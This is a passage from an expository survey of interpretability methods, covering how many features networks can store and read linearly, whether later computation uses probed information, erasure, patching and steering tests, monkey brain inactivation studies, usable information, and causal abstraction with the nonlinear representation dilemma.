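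Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly from reading them linearly. Storage is linear if the activation h is a sum of m fixed vectors aᵢ, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's strength zᵢ, as Elhage and colleagues described. Access is linear if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

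Features can be stored linearly without all being linearly decodable. Suppose two features, z₁ and z₂, are each 0 or 1, and a network stores them as the single number h = z₁ + 2z₂. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both features. z₂ is on when h is at least 2, so one threshold can read it. But z₁ is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2, so no single threshold can separate the two cases.

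With many features, the difficulty is interference. The probe for feature i gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other features j

and every other active feature adds its own small error. Suppose at most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is at most μ. In the worst case the errors all have the same sign and add up to about kμ. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, we need μ to be no more than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps that shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

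Garg and colleagues prove that this k² is nearly unavoidable. With linear access, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as

k² log m

up to constants and a factor of log k. If readers may be nonlinear, classic results on compressed sensing from the 2000s bring this down to about

k log(m/k)

The nonlinear method in those results looks for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the activation.

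Both formulas allow an enormous number of features because m appears only inside the logarithm. By the random construction in the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough to store a million features and read them linearly to within 0.5 when ten are active at once. Storing a second million would take only about 1,100 more dimensions, but having twenty features active instead of ten would raise the total to about 88,000. The number of features active at once therefore limits linear access much more than the number stored.

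These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features. In a typical combination, the errors have different signs and partly cancel, so a probe that may sometimes be wrong can use fewer dimensions. Allowing a threshold hardly helps, since Garg and colleagues prove almost the same lower bound for binary features and probes whose scores only have to land on the right side of it. Passing the probe's score through an increasing function doesn't help either.

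A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction only if the other active features don't interfere too much. This qualifies Elhage and colleagues' argument for expecting linear features, which was that the neuron can pick out anything stored this way.

The onion is an example of linear storage without linear access. If each combination of a token and a position counts as one feature, the formula for the onion is a sum of fixed vectors, as linear storage requires. There are then 270 features, with up to nine active at once, so k log(m/k) is about 31 and k² log m is about 450. The GRUs with 48 and 64 entries, which fall between these values, used onions, while those with 512 or more had a separate subspace for each position. This agreement may be luck, since the theory doesn't specify the constants and the features in this task can't occur in every combination. But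 it fits the idea that a network with limited space will store more than a linear decoder can extract, and read it back in several steps.

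## Whether later computation uses the information

The small recurrent networks that stored sequences by magnitude held tokens that no linear probe could decode. We count those tokens as represented because the networks used them to repeat the whole sequence. This suggests a rival criterion, that a state represents a concept only if later computation uses the information the state carries about it. Pohl and colleagues call this relation functionality. The criterion admits any format that the rest of the network can use, including the onion, but excludes information that later computation doesn't use, even if a linear probe could easily extract it.

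### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a philosophical version of the criterion designed for probing experiments. The activations a network produces on a task represent a property of the inputs if they meet three conditions:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform the task.
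- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

The third condition is the least familiar. Suppose BERT, a language model from Google, is judging whether sentences are grammatical and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation is true only if BERT has an internal state that stands for part of speech and that state is wrong about this word.

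*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information by itself can't be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together, and smoke from a smoke machine only shows that the correlation is weaker than we thought. But a thermometer that shows 30 degrees in a cold room is wrong, because its function is to show the temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory on this contrast, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Nobody assigns functions to the individual activations of a trained network, but we can look at how later layers use them.

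*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network that has to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning both match or neither does. One of its internal states tracks whether the second pair matches, and the later computation relies on that state. In a flawed version of the network, two different inputs put the state in its "same" condition, and the network outputs the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same, which helps explain the wrong label.

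If a part-of-speech probe wrongly labels "waltzes" a verb, the probe may have misread the activation, or it may have correctly read a mistake in BERT. Harding proposes an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. We change the activation so that probes label the word a noun, leave everything else in it alone, and run the rest of the network. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the mistake was probably BERT's. If BERT's activations carried no information about part of speech, they could not misrepresent it, and the error would need another explanation.

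*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, that a representation must be capable of error. One argument for the third condition is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who systematically misreads an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if they stay on them. These cases show that accuracy alone doesn't determine success. But they don't show that a state could represent the streets without being capable of error, and the second map is wrong about most of the city.

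Yetman and Harding agree that causal influence on a model's output is not enough to show that the model uses the information. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map isn't using its information about streets. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who expects a change in a representation to change behaviour "in *intelligible ways relating to the putative content*". An edit that just makes a model's answers worse is therefore weaker evidence of use than one that changes its answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

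### Decodable properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same for whether the subject was singular and for whether the object was singular.

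The table shows the probe's accuracy (in percent) on one of the architectures tested, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same for both kinds of training. In another experiment, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the letter strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe still detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

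These experiments used nonlinear probes, so the results concern whether the information is present rather than whether it is linearly encoded. They also show only that the network didn't need the property for the task. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one, since nothing in training would have discouraged it.

Correlations in the test data can also make a concept look important when the network doesn't rely on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise skin cancers. They then audited it on pictures with the outline of a microscope lens added, a feature absent from the training data. The more often the outline appeared with melanoma in the audit pictures, the more importance a linear probe assigned to it, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts they tested. This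 is probably because a probe can predict the outline from the classifier's encoding of melanoma, which the classifier needs anyway.

Their own method divides each layer's variance among all the concepts at once and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. The lens accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers by this measure. When the researchers trained other classifiers on data in which the lens did predict melanoma, its share at the output rose from about 0 to 43% as the correlation got stronger. The lens was present in the early layers of both kinds of classifier, but it remained present at the output only in those that had learned the shortcut.

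Measuring how much of a layer's variance a concept accounts for is a useful check on probes, but it doesn't directly test whether the network uses the concept. Lampinen and colleagues' networks relied on features that accounted for only about 5% of a layer's variance, so a small share is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

How decodable a concept is and how much the network relies on it can also diverge during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia language models through 19 stages of training. For each of 12 concepts, they found the directions a linear probe uses. They then measured how much of the prediction error's sensitivity to small changes in the activations lay along those directions, compared with random directions and a control task.

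In the larger model, this sensitivity mostly peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps for concepts such as part of speech, then declined, while probe accuracy usually kept rising or levelled off. So a probe may work equally well at two stages of training even though the information it reads matters less to the model's predictions at the later stage. But the sensitivity for part of speech stayed above the control level, so the model probably still used that information. The measure is also a share of the total, so it can fall because other things have become more important.

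### Erasing, patching and steering

To test use directly, researchers change the activation and observe the output. A very small network shows how these tests work and how they go wrong. It comes from an argument between two groups of researchers, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The network copies a number x. Its hidden layer has three units,

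H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

and its output is

0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3 = x

A linear probe can read x perfectly from H1 or from H3, but the output depends on x only through H3.

**Erasing** means removing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. A common method is to fit a linear probe, remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights, and repeat with new probes until none beats chance. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations. In the small network, setting H1 to zero doesn't change the output, but setting H3 to zero makes the output zero.

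Wang and colleagues describe how Elazar and colleagues estimated how much a language model relies on a decodable property by removing the directions a linear probe had found and measuring the change in the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

Erasing only what linear probes can read can miss information that later layers use. In the two-bit XOR layer, no linear probe beats chance, so the procedure would remove nothing. A later layer could still compute the XOR from the two bits, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. Harding avoids this by requiring the edit to prevent every probe that plausibly models how later layers process the activation from recovering the information. If those layers are nonlinear, some of the probes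 must be nonlinear too. Harding doesn't specify exactly which probes qualify.

Erasing one property can also destroy other information. Given "The man with the children ... at us", BERT should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". If it stops doing so after we remove the information about which nouns are singular, it may have been using that information, or the edit may also have scrambled its encoding of the sentence's structure, so that it no longer links the verb to "man" rather than "children". Harding therefore also requires that probes for every other property give the same outputs before and after the edit. In practice, an experimenter can check only a few other properties.

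**Patching** replaces activations instead of removing information from them. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, we run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. We then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation at that component. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Cao asks for this kind of content-specific change, which damage alone would be unlikely to produce.

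To locate a concept more exactly, researchers patch a single direction. For a direction v of length 1, let p be the amount of an activation that lies along v. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p for A − p for B) × v

In the small network, let x be 5 on input A and 1 on input B. The activation on B is (1, 0, 1). Patching along H3 changes it to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

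Now let v point halfway between H1 and H2. The two activations differ by 4 in H1, so the patch adds 2 to H1 and 2 to H2. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is

0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The patch works perfectly, although the network normally uses neither unit. H1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. H2 can affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. The direction between them gets its variation from H1 and its effect on the output from H2.

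**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the activation instead of copying values from another input. Adding 1 to H2 raises the output by 2, even though H2 is zero on every real input. Steering therefore shows that a direction *can* affect the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

Even passing several tests isn't conclusive, because the mixed direction between H1 and H2 passes all of them:

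| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H1 and H2 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read x from it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Erasing it changes the output | no | no | yes | yes |
| Patching it carries x across | no | no | yes | yes |
| Steering along it changes the output | no | yes | yes | yes |

Erasing the mixed direction leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which gives an output of zero. Setting both H1 and H2 to zero removes the mixed direction and more, but the output is still x. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the first result that the network needs the information in the mixed direction to produce its output.

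### Is the misleading direction an illusion?

Researchers are likely to run into such directions because some methods search for whichever direction has the largest effect when patched. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 using unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, but earlier work had found that its layer contributed very little to this task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Further experiments supported this second direction, and Makelov and colleagues think patching in the residual stream is less likely to mislead.

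Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". The small network's output can be written as x − x + x, where the mixed direction carries x to the output, another direction through H1 and H2 cancels it, and H3 supplies x again. They regard this as a second correct description of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues accept the algebra, but their results suggest that such cancelling pairs would exist in nearly every layer between two components that communicate a feature. They find it implausible that all of these pairs are real parts of how the model works.

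Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that the next weights ignore and a remainder, then patches only the remainder. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. But when they apply the test to H3, which both sides accept as the right answer, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects H3.

This result depends on the remainder's length. If we stretch the remainder back to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives 5 again. The mixed direction then passes too, because both directions have the same remainder once it is stretched. We therefore can't use the small network to show that either version of the test works.

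The GPT-2 evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Wu and colleagues report that patching directions in this kind of layer switched the model to the expected name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how much the patch changed the two names' scores, and those scores can shift a lot without changing the model's answer.

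This argument is partly about what to call the phenomenon. The important point for the use criterion is that, on either side's account, a direction can carry information and change the output when edited, even though the network would do just as well without the units that contain it.

### Silencing areas of the monkey brain

An edit can also have no effect even when the network uses the concept. Suppose a network keeps two copies of a concept and answers "yes" if either copy is on. Turning off only one copy doesn't change the answer, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. Some networks also have backups that are normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found components in language models that become active when an experimenter disables another.

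Neuroscientists have argued for years about a null result of this kind. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and looks left or right to report their overall direction. The middle temporal area (MT, called V5/MT+ in human studies) responds to the motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seem to add up the evidence over time, and their activity predicts the monkey's choice.

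There is strong evidence that monkeys use the information in MT to judge motion. As Pohl and colleagues recount, stimulating MT neurons that prefer one direction makes monkeys more likely to report that direction, and chemical lesions in MT impair motion perception. In 2016, Katz and colleagues silenced MT and LIP with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT made the monkeys worse at the task. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their choices, so they apparently didn't need the strong decision signals there.

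In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that other areas had taken over. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, covering about 1.5 times the volume silenced in earlier studies, and followed the effect trial by trial. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

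In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear effect, they were initially right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by 500, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was weaker in later sessions. An experimenter who averaged over long sessions, or silenced only part of LIP, could easily have missed the bias.

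Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result doesn't rule out a causal role, or in their words, "causation does not imply necessity". Their evidence for this is good, but it is less clear that the monkeys' choices depend on LIP adding up evidence. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere mainly biased the monkeys against one side and had no consistent effect on how well they used the evidence. They would show the same bias if LIP only helped them attend to that side. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the other hemisphere's LIP was intact and has evidence for both options, so we should mainly expect a bias. This is plausible, but it means the two explanations are hard to distinguish with this experiment.

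Katz's monkeys may also have decided without adding up evidence over time, because their display had very noticeable moving elements. Jeurissen and colleagues see little reason to expect LIP to matter in that case. Monkeys can also compensate for the silencing of MT neurons, and Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which they did so within a single trial.

### A choice signal without local firing

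*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that a signal can predict a choice without contributing to it. The team recorded from visual area MT in two monkeys that judged motion, and from V4 in two others that judged shapes. The recordings included local field potentials, slow electrical signals that partly reflect input from other brain areas. The drug muscimol stops local neurons from firing but leaves some of this signal in place.

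Silencing either area made the monkeys less sensitive to the stimulus, so both areas contribute to these tasks. The researchers then measured how well the field potentials predicted the monkeys' choices. They used choice probability, which works like AUROC and is 0.5 if the signal carries no information about the choice. The table gives the averages for all four monkeys shortly after the stimulus appeared.

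| Frequency of the signal | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz (high gamma) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 Hz (low gamma) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

These effects are small, but the low-gamma signal still predicted choices when no local neuron was firing. The silenced neurons could not have passed it on, so it probably reached the area from elsewhere. Before silencing, a decoder could have predicted the choice about equally well from either band.

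Hou and colleagues infer from the loss of the high-gamma signal that it contributes to decisions. This part of the argument is weaker because high-gamma activity closely follows local firing, so we would expect silencing to abolish its relationship with choice whether or not the brain was using it. The drop in the monkeys' performance is better evidence that the areas matter, but it doesn't show which signal in them contributes to decisions.

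### What a null result can show

Ravichander and colleagues think null results are the more informative ones. They argue that if a model does its task equally well after someone suppresses a property, the model doesn't need that property. This is compatible with Jeurissen and colleagues' warning, because a network can use something it doesn't need. A null result can show that the network can do the task without this information in this place, but not that the intact network does it that way.

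Even the weaker conclusion requires that the edit removed the information in every format the later layers can read, and that the output measure was sensitive enough to detect a difference. Neither is easy to guarantee in monkeys. In an artificial network, we can repeat exactly the same input, and the network can't relearn between trials because its weights are frozen. We can also hold the other components at their pre-edit values. If the edit now changes the output, a backup component had been compensating for it. This test doesn't detect two copies that are both active all the time, so we would also have to erase the information from several places at once.

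Positive results, by contrast, can wrongly suggest that later computation uses the information. Silencing one brain area may disturb another that depends on its input, and erasing one property from BERT may scramble another. Positive results are most convincing when the effect is specific. After Nanda and colleagues edited OthelloGPT's representation of the board, its predicted moves fit the altered board, which damage alone would be very unlikely to cause.

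### Information that nothing uses yet

A more basic objection to the use criterion is that it makes representation depend too much on the chosen task. Harding defines use relative to a task, so a state might represent a concept on one set of inputs and not on another. Yetman considers this a reasonable choice for experiments but too narrow for a general definition. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two points in the city, not only how they made one trip. Yetman therefore asks whether the system *can* use the information, and whether the information supports behaviour related to the concept across many conditions.

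On Yetman's account, carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. A map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the printer's stock, because nothing the map's owner does depends on that information.

Whether a layer meets the use criterion can depend on which inputs are tested. Suppose a layer contains a concept c and a switch g, each 0 or 1, and later layers output the product gc. If g is 0 on every test input, erasing or steering c doesn't change the output, so by the use criterion the layer doesn't represent c, even though a linear probe would find it. But on any input that sets g to 1, the output depends entirely on c.

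H1 in the small copying network is unused in a different way. Its outgoing weight is zero, so no input can make it affect the output, and only further training could. The same may be true of GPT-2's circles for the days of the week. The model didn't seem able to calculate with them, although they might serve some task that nobody has tested. A probe can't distinguish information blocked by a closed gate from information with no connection to the output, and an erasure test on ordinary inputs shows no effect for either.

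To tell them apart, we have to trace the later weights or find an input that opens the gate, and neither is easy in a large model. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that interventions support claims about cause and effect but don't necessarily predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. The claim that a network could use the information is therefore much harder to refute than the claim that it does use it on the inputs tested, since a failed search for the right input may only mean that the search was too short.

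## How powerful a reader to allow

Linear probes can miss information that a network uses. A more powerful reader might find that information, but it can also perform computations that the network never did, and its success is then little evidence about the network.

### A reader with no limits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting a probe's power. They think a probe should estimate the mutual information between activations and a concept. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on this information, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complicated. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe finds the concept in the activations or just learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that contain the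 information.

Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they point out themselves. Processing can't add information. For a concept s, an activation r and any function c,

I(s;r) ≥ I(s;c(r))

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they hold no more information about grammar than the sentence does. They almost certainly hold no less either. There are far more possible activations than sentences, so two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, someone could therefore work out the sentence from the activations and then analyse its grammar. Applying the inequality in both directions gives

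I(s; sentence) = I(s; activations)

So a perfect probe would get the same score on BERT's activations as on the raw text, and that score would reflect properties of English rather than of BERT.

Real probes don't recover all the information in a network's activations. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Since BERT's activations determine the word, they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as its fastText vector does. In English, deep probes reduced the uncertainty about the part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated information was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. BERT's activations can't actually hold less information, so it must have been harder to extract from them with the data available. The researchers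 conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", which they don't attempt to give.

A definition of "represents" has to account for how much computation the reader can do. Suppose an army intercepts the enemy's encrypted orders. The key is usually much shorter than the message, so only one key is likely to turn the text into sensible orders, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key. The encrypted text therefore has high mutual information with the enemy's plans. (The exception is a random key as long as the message, which makes the encrypted text independent of the plans.) But an army that can't break the cipher learns nothing from the text. If "represents" only meant "contains information about", the encrypted text would represent the plans about as well as the original orders do.

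### Information for a particular reader

Xu and colleagues use the example of encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), where they define information relative to a family V of readers. Each reader outputs a probability for each value of the concept. Let H_V(s|r) be the lowest average log loss that any reader in V achieves when it sees the activation, and H_V(s) the lowest it achieves when it doesn't. The usable information is the difference:

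I_V(r→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

Usable information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it measures linear decodability in bits if V contains only linear probes. The table gives the usable information about whether two bits differ.

| Activation | Linear readers | Quadratic readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

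A quadratic reader can recover the answer from (a, b) because it can multiply the entries. A linear probe was useless for estimating this layer's sensitivity, but its result of 0 bits correctly measures how much information a linear reader can use.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Adding the entry ab raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message raises the information usable by someone without the key. We can therefore describe the ventral visual stream as increasing the linearly usable information about objects, even though no stage can add to the total information about them.

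*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A linear reader given the pair of bits (a, b) gets no usable information about whether they differ. In the other direction, being given only whether the bits differ lets the reader rule out two of the four possible pairs, which is worth 1 bit.

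This definition makes ease of extraction precise, but it doesn't tell us which family to choose.

### Charging for complexity

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing, which charges a reader for its complexity. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a list of activations, but only Ann has the labels, and she wants to send them to Ben in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe, followed by whatever Ben still needs to recover the labels from its predictions:

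total = bits to describe the probe + bits to describe the labels given the probe

The second term is approximately equal to the probe's total log loss. A probe that memorises random labels saves no bits, because describing the probe takes about as many bits as listing the labels.

Suppose the XOR example has 1,000 inputs, half of them with differing bits, and each weight takes 10 bits to describe. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. On the layer (a, b), a linear probe adds 30 bits for its two weights and offset but doesn't shorten the labels, so the total is 1,030 bits. A quadratic probe has six coefficients, for 1, a, b, a², b² and ab, which take 60 bits. It predicts every label almost with certainty, so the labels add almost nothing and the total is about 60 bits. On the layer (a, b, ab), a linear probe can do the same with four coefficients, or about 40 bits. The labels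 can therefore be sent in far fewer than 1,000 bits from either layer, but the extra entry saves about 20 more.

Ann can also avoid sending the weights. She sends a few labels directly, and she and Ben each train the same probe on them. She then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and so on. The total is now small if the probe can learn the concept from few examples.

The number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on the code we use. A general quadratic probe on activations with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe, so describing it at 10 bits per coefficient would take about 84 million bits. But the XOR of two features that lie along directions needs only the product of two weighted sums, which takes about 8,200 weights. A code with a short way to write such products can therefore describe a probe for this XOR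 in about a thousandth as many bits.

### Matching an algorithm under intervention

Another way to constrain a powerful reader is to test whether it predicts the effects of changing the network. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed into a general theory of interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if corresponding changes have the same effects in both.

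Take again the task of judging whether two pairs of items agree. One algorithm first computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches. It then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. To find out whether the network has a state for L, we use an *interchange intervention*, which patches the network and the algorithm in parallel:

1. Run both on a base input, such as A A, B C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
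2. Run both on a source input, such as D E, F F, where L is false.
3. Copy L from the source run into the base run of the algorithm. L and R are now both false, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. Copy the network's supposed state for L in the same way, and check whether its answer also becomes "yes".

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

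We can look for the state for L in a transformed version of the activation instead of in a set of neurons. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of d numbers. We apply φ to both activations, swap the numbers assigned to L, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers. If φ is a rotation, we are looking for L along directions, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on this task where a rotation worked but no grouping of individual neurons did. With a nonlinear φ, we could in principle find other arrangements.

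The alignment map now plays the part of the reader, and the danger is again that it does the network's work. Consider a network with the layer (a, b) that outputs a and ignores b. An odd algorithm for the same task is

v = ab, output = vb

Since b² is 1, the output is always a. Let φ flip the sign of the first entry whenever the second is negative, so that φ(a, b) = (ab, b), and assign the first new entry to v. With the base (+1, +1) and the source (+1, −1), the swap changes v from +1 to −1, so the algorithm outputs −1. In the network, the swap gives (−1, +1), which φ⁻¹ leaves unchanged, so the network also outputs −1. The two outputs also agree for every other base and source.

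The network ignores b, and φ computes the XOR of a and b. The interchange accuracy is still 100%, which makes the network appear to compute the XOR on its way to the answer. No linear φ could produce this result, because for a fixed base it would make the edited output a weighted sum of the source's two bits plus a constant, and such a sum can't match their product.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

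Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable map exists much more generally. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
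- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The network and the algorithm have to compute the same answers, a condition people often drop when they shorten the result to "any network can be mapped to any algorithm".

The proof relies on each activation identifying its input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variables and put them in separate entries, with everything else in the spare ones. A swap usually creates a combination that no input produces, so φ⁻¹ can send that combination to any activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, whatever the network does.

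If we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, but if we allow every map, the test can't fail. Philosophers have worried about something similar since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation.

A theorem about what exists doesn't show that anyone can find the map by training. Sutter and colleagues tested this with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In their most informative experiment, they knew which algorithm each network used. The task had three pairs of items. If P, Q and R are whether each pair matches, the answer is

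(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R)

One network was trained to follow the left side and another to follow the right side. With linear maps, the correct algorithm matched perfectly from the second layer on, while the wrong one reached only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference nearly vanished, so the maps could no longer be used to tell which algorithm a network had learned.

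They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With nonlinear maps, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes the network solves the task. The experiment therefore shows that a trained map can supply a computation the network lacks.

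As the model trained, the map could be simpler. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. This fits the idea that training untangles the information a task needs. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this result as support for the linear hypothesis, but say they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

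### Testing the map on new inputs

One reply is that such maps overfit. The Pythia experiment tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random version of the largest model. On the trained version, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. This is a much better test, because a map that has to work for new names can't just memorise what to do with each name.

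Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on generalisation. They accept that under an unrestricted map the network implements the algorithm in some sense, since the map lets us control the output. But they argue that the map explains the network's behaviour only if it helps us predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces agree, and we think the child does so by computing L and R. We should then expect the child to manage with arrows too. If the child can't, the internal state probably didn't represent sameness in general. They also cite work on language models by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

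They also mention that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps, even with reversible neural networks. But on the task with two pairs, the difficulty arose with only one of the three algorithms tested, the one that stores the first item itself and then computes the answer in a single step. The map for that algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy, while the maps for the other two were nearly perfect.

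Generalisation doesn't completely remove the dilemma. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the nonlinear maps worked on new inputs but still couldn't identify the right algorithm. The map for the network that copies a is correct on all four possible inputs, so it can't fail on a new one. The problem is that it computes the XOR itself. We therefore need to limit what the map can compute as well as test it on new inputs.

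Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a language model correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined state from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" could then change the next word from "is" to "are", making it look as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

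This resembles the mixed direction in the small network that copied a number, except that here the model normally uses the direction that affects the output. The researchers found such spurious features in pretrained models, both for agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. Even with a linear map, then, high interchange accuracy is not enough to show that a network uses a feature.

### Readers that don't depend on coordinates

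The usual argument for allowing only linear readers is that a single neuron can compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. This sets a clear limit on the reader's power, but thousands of neurons in the next layer receive the same activation, and later layers combine their outputs.

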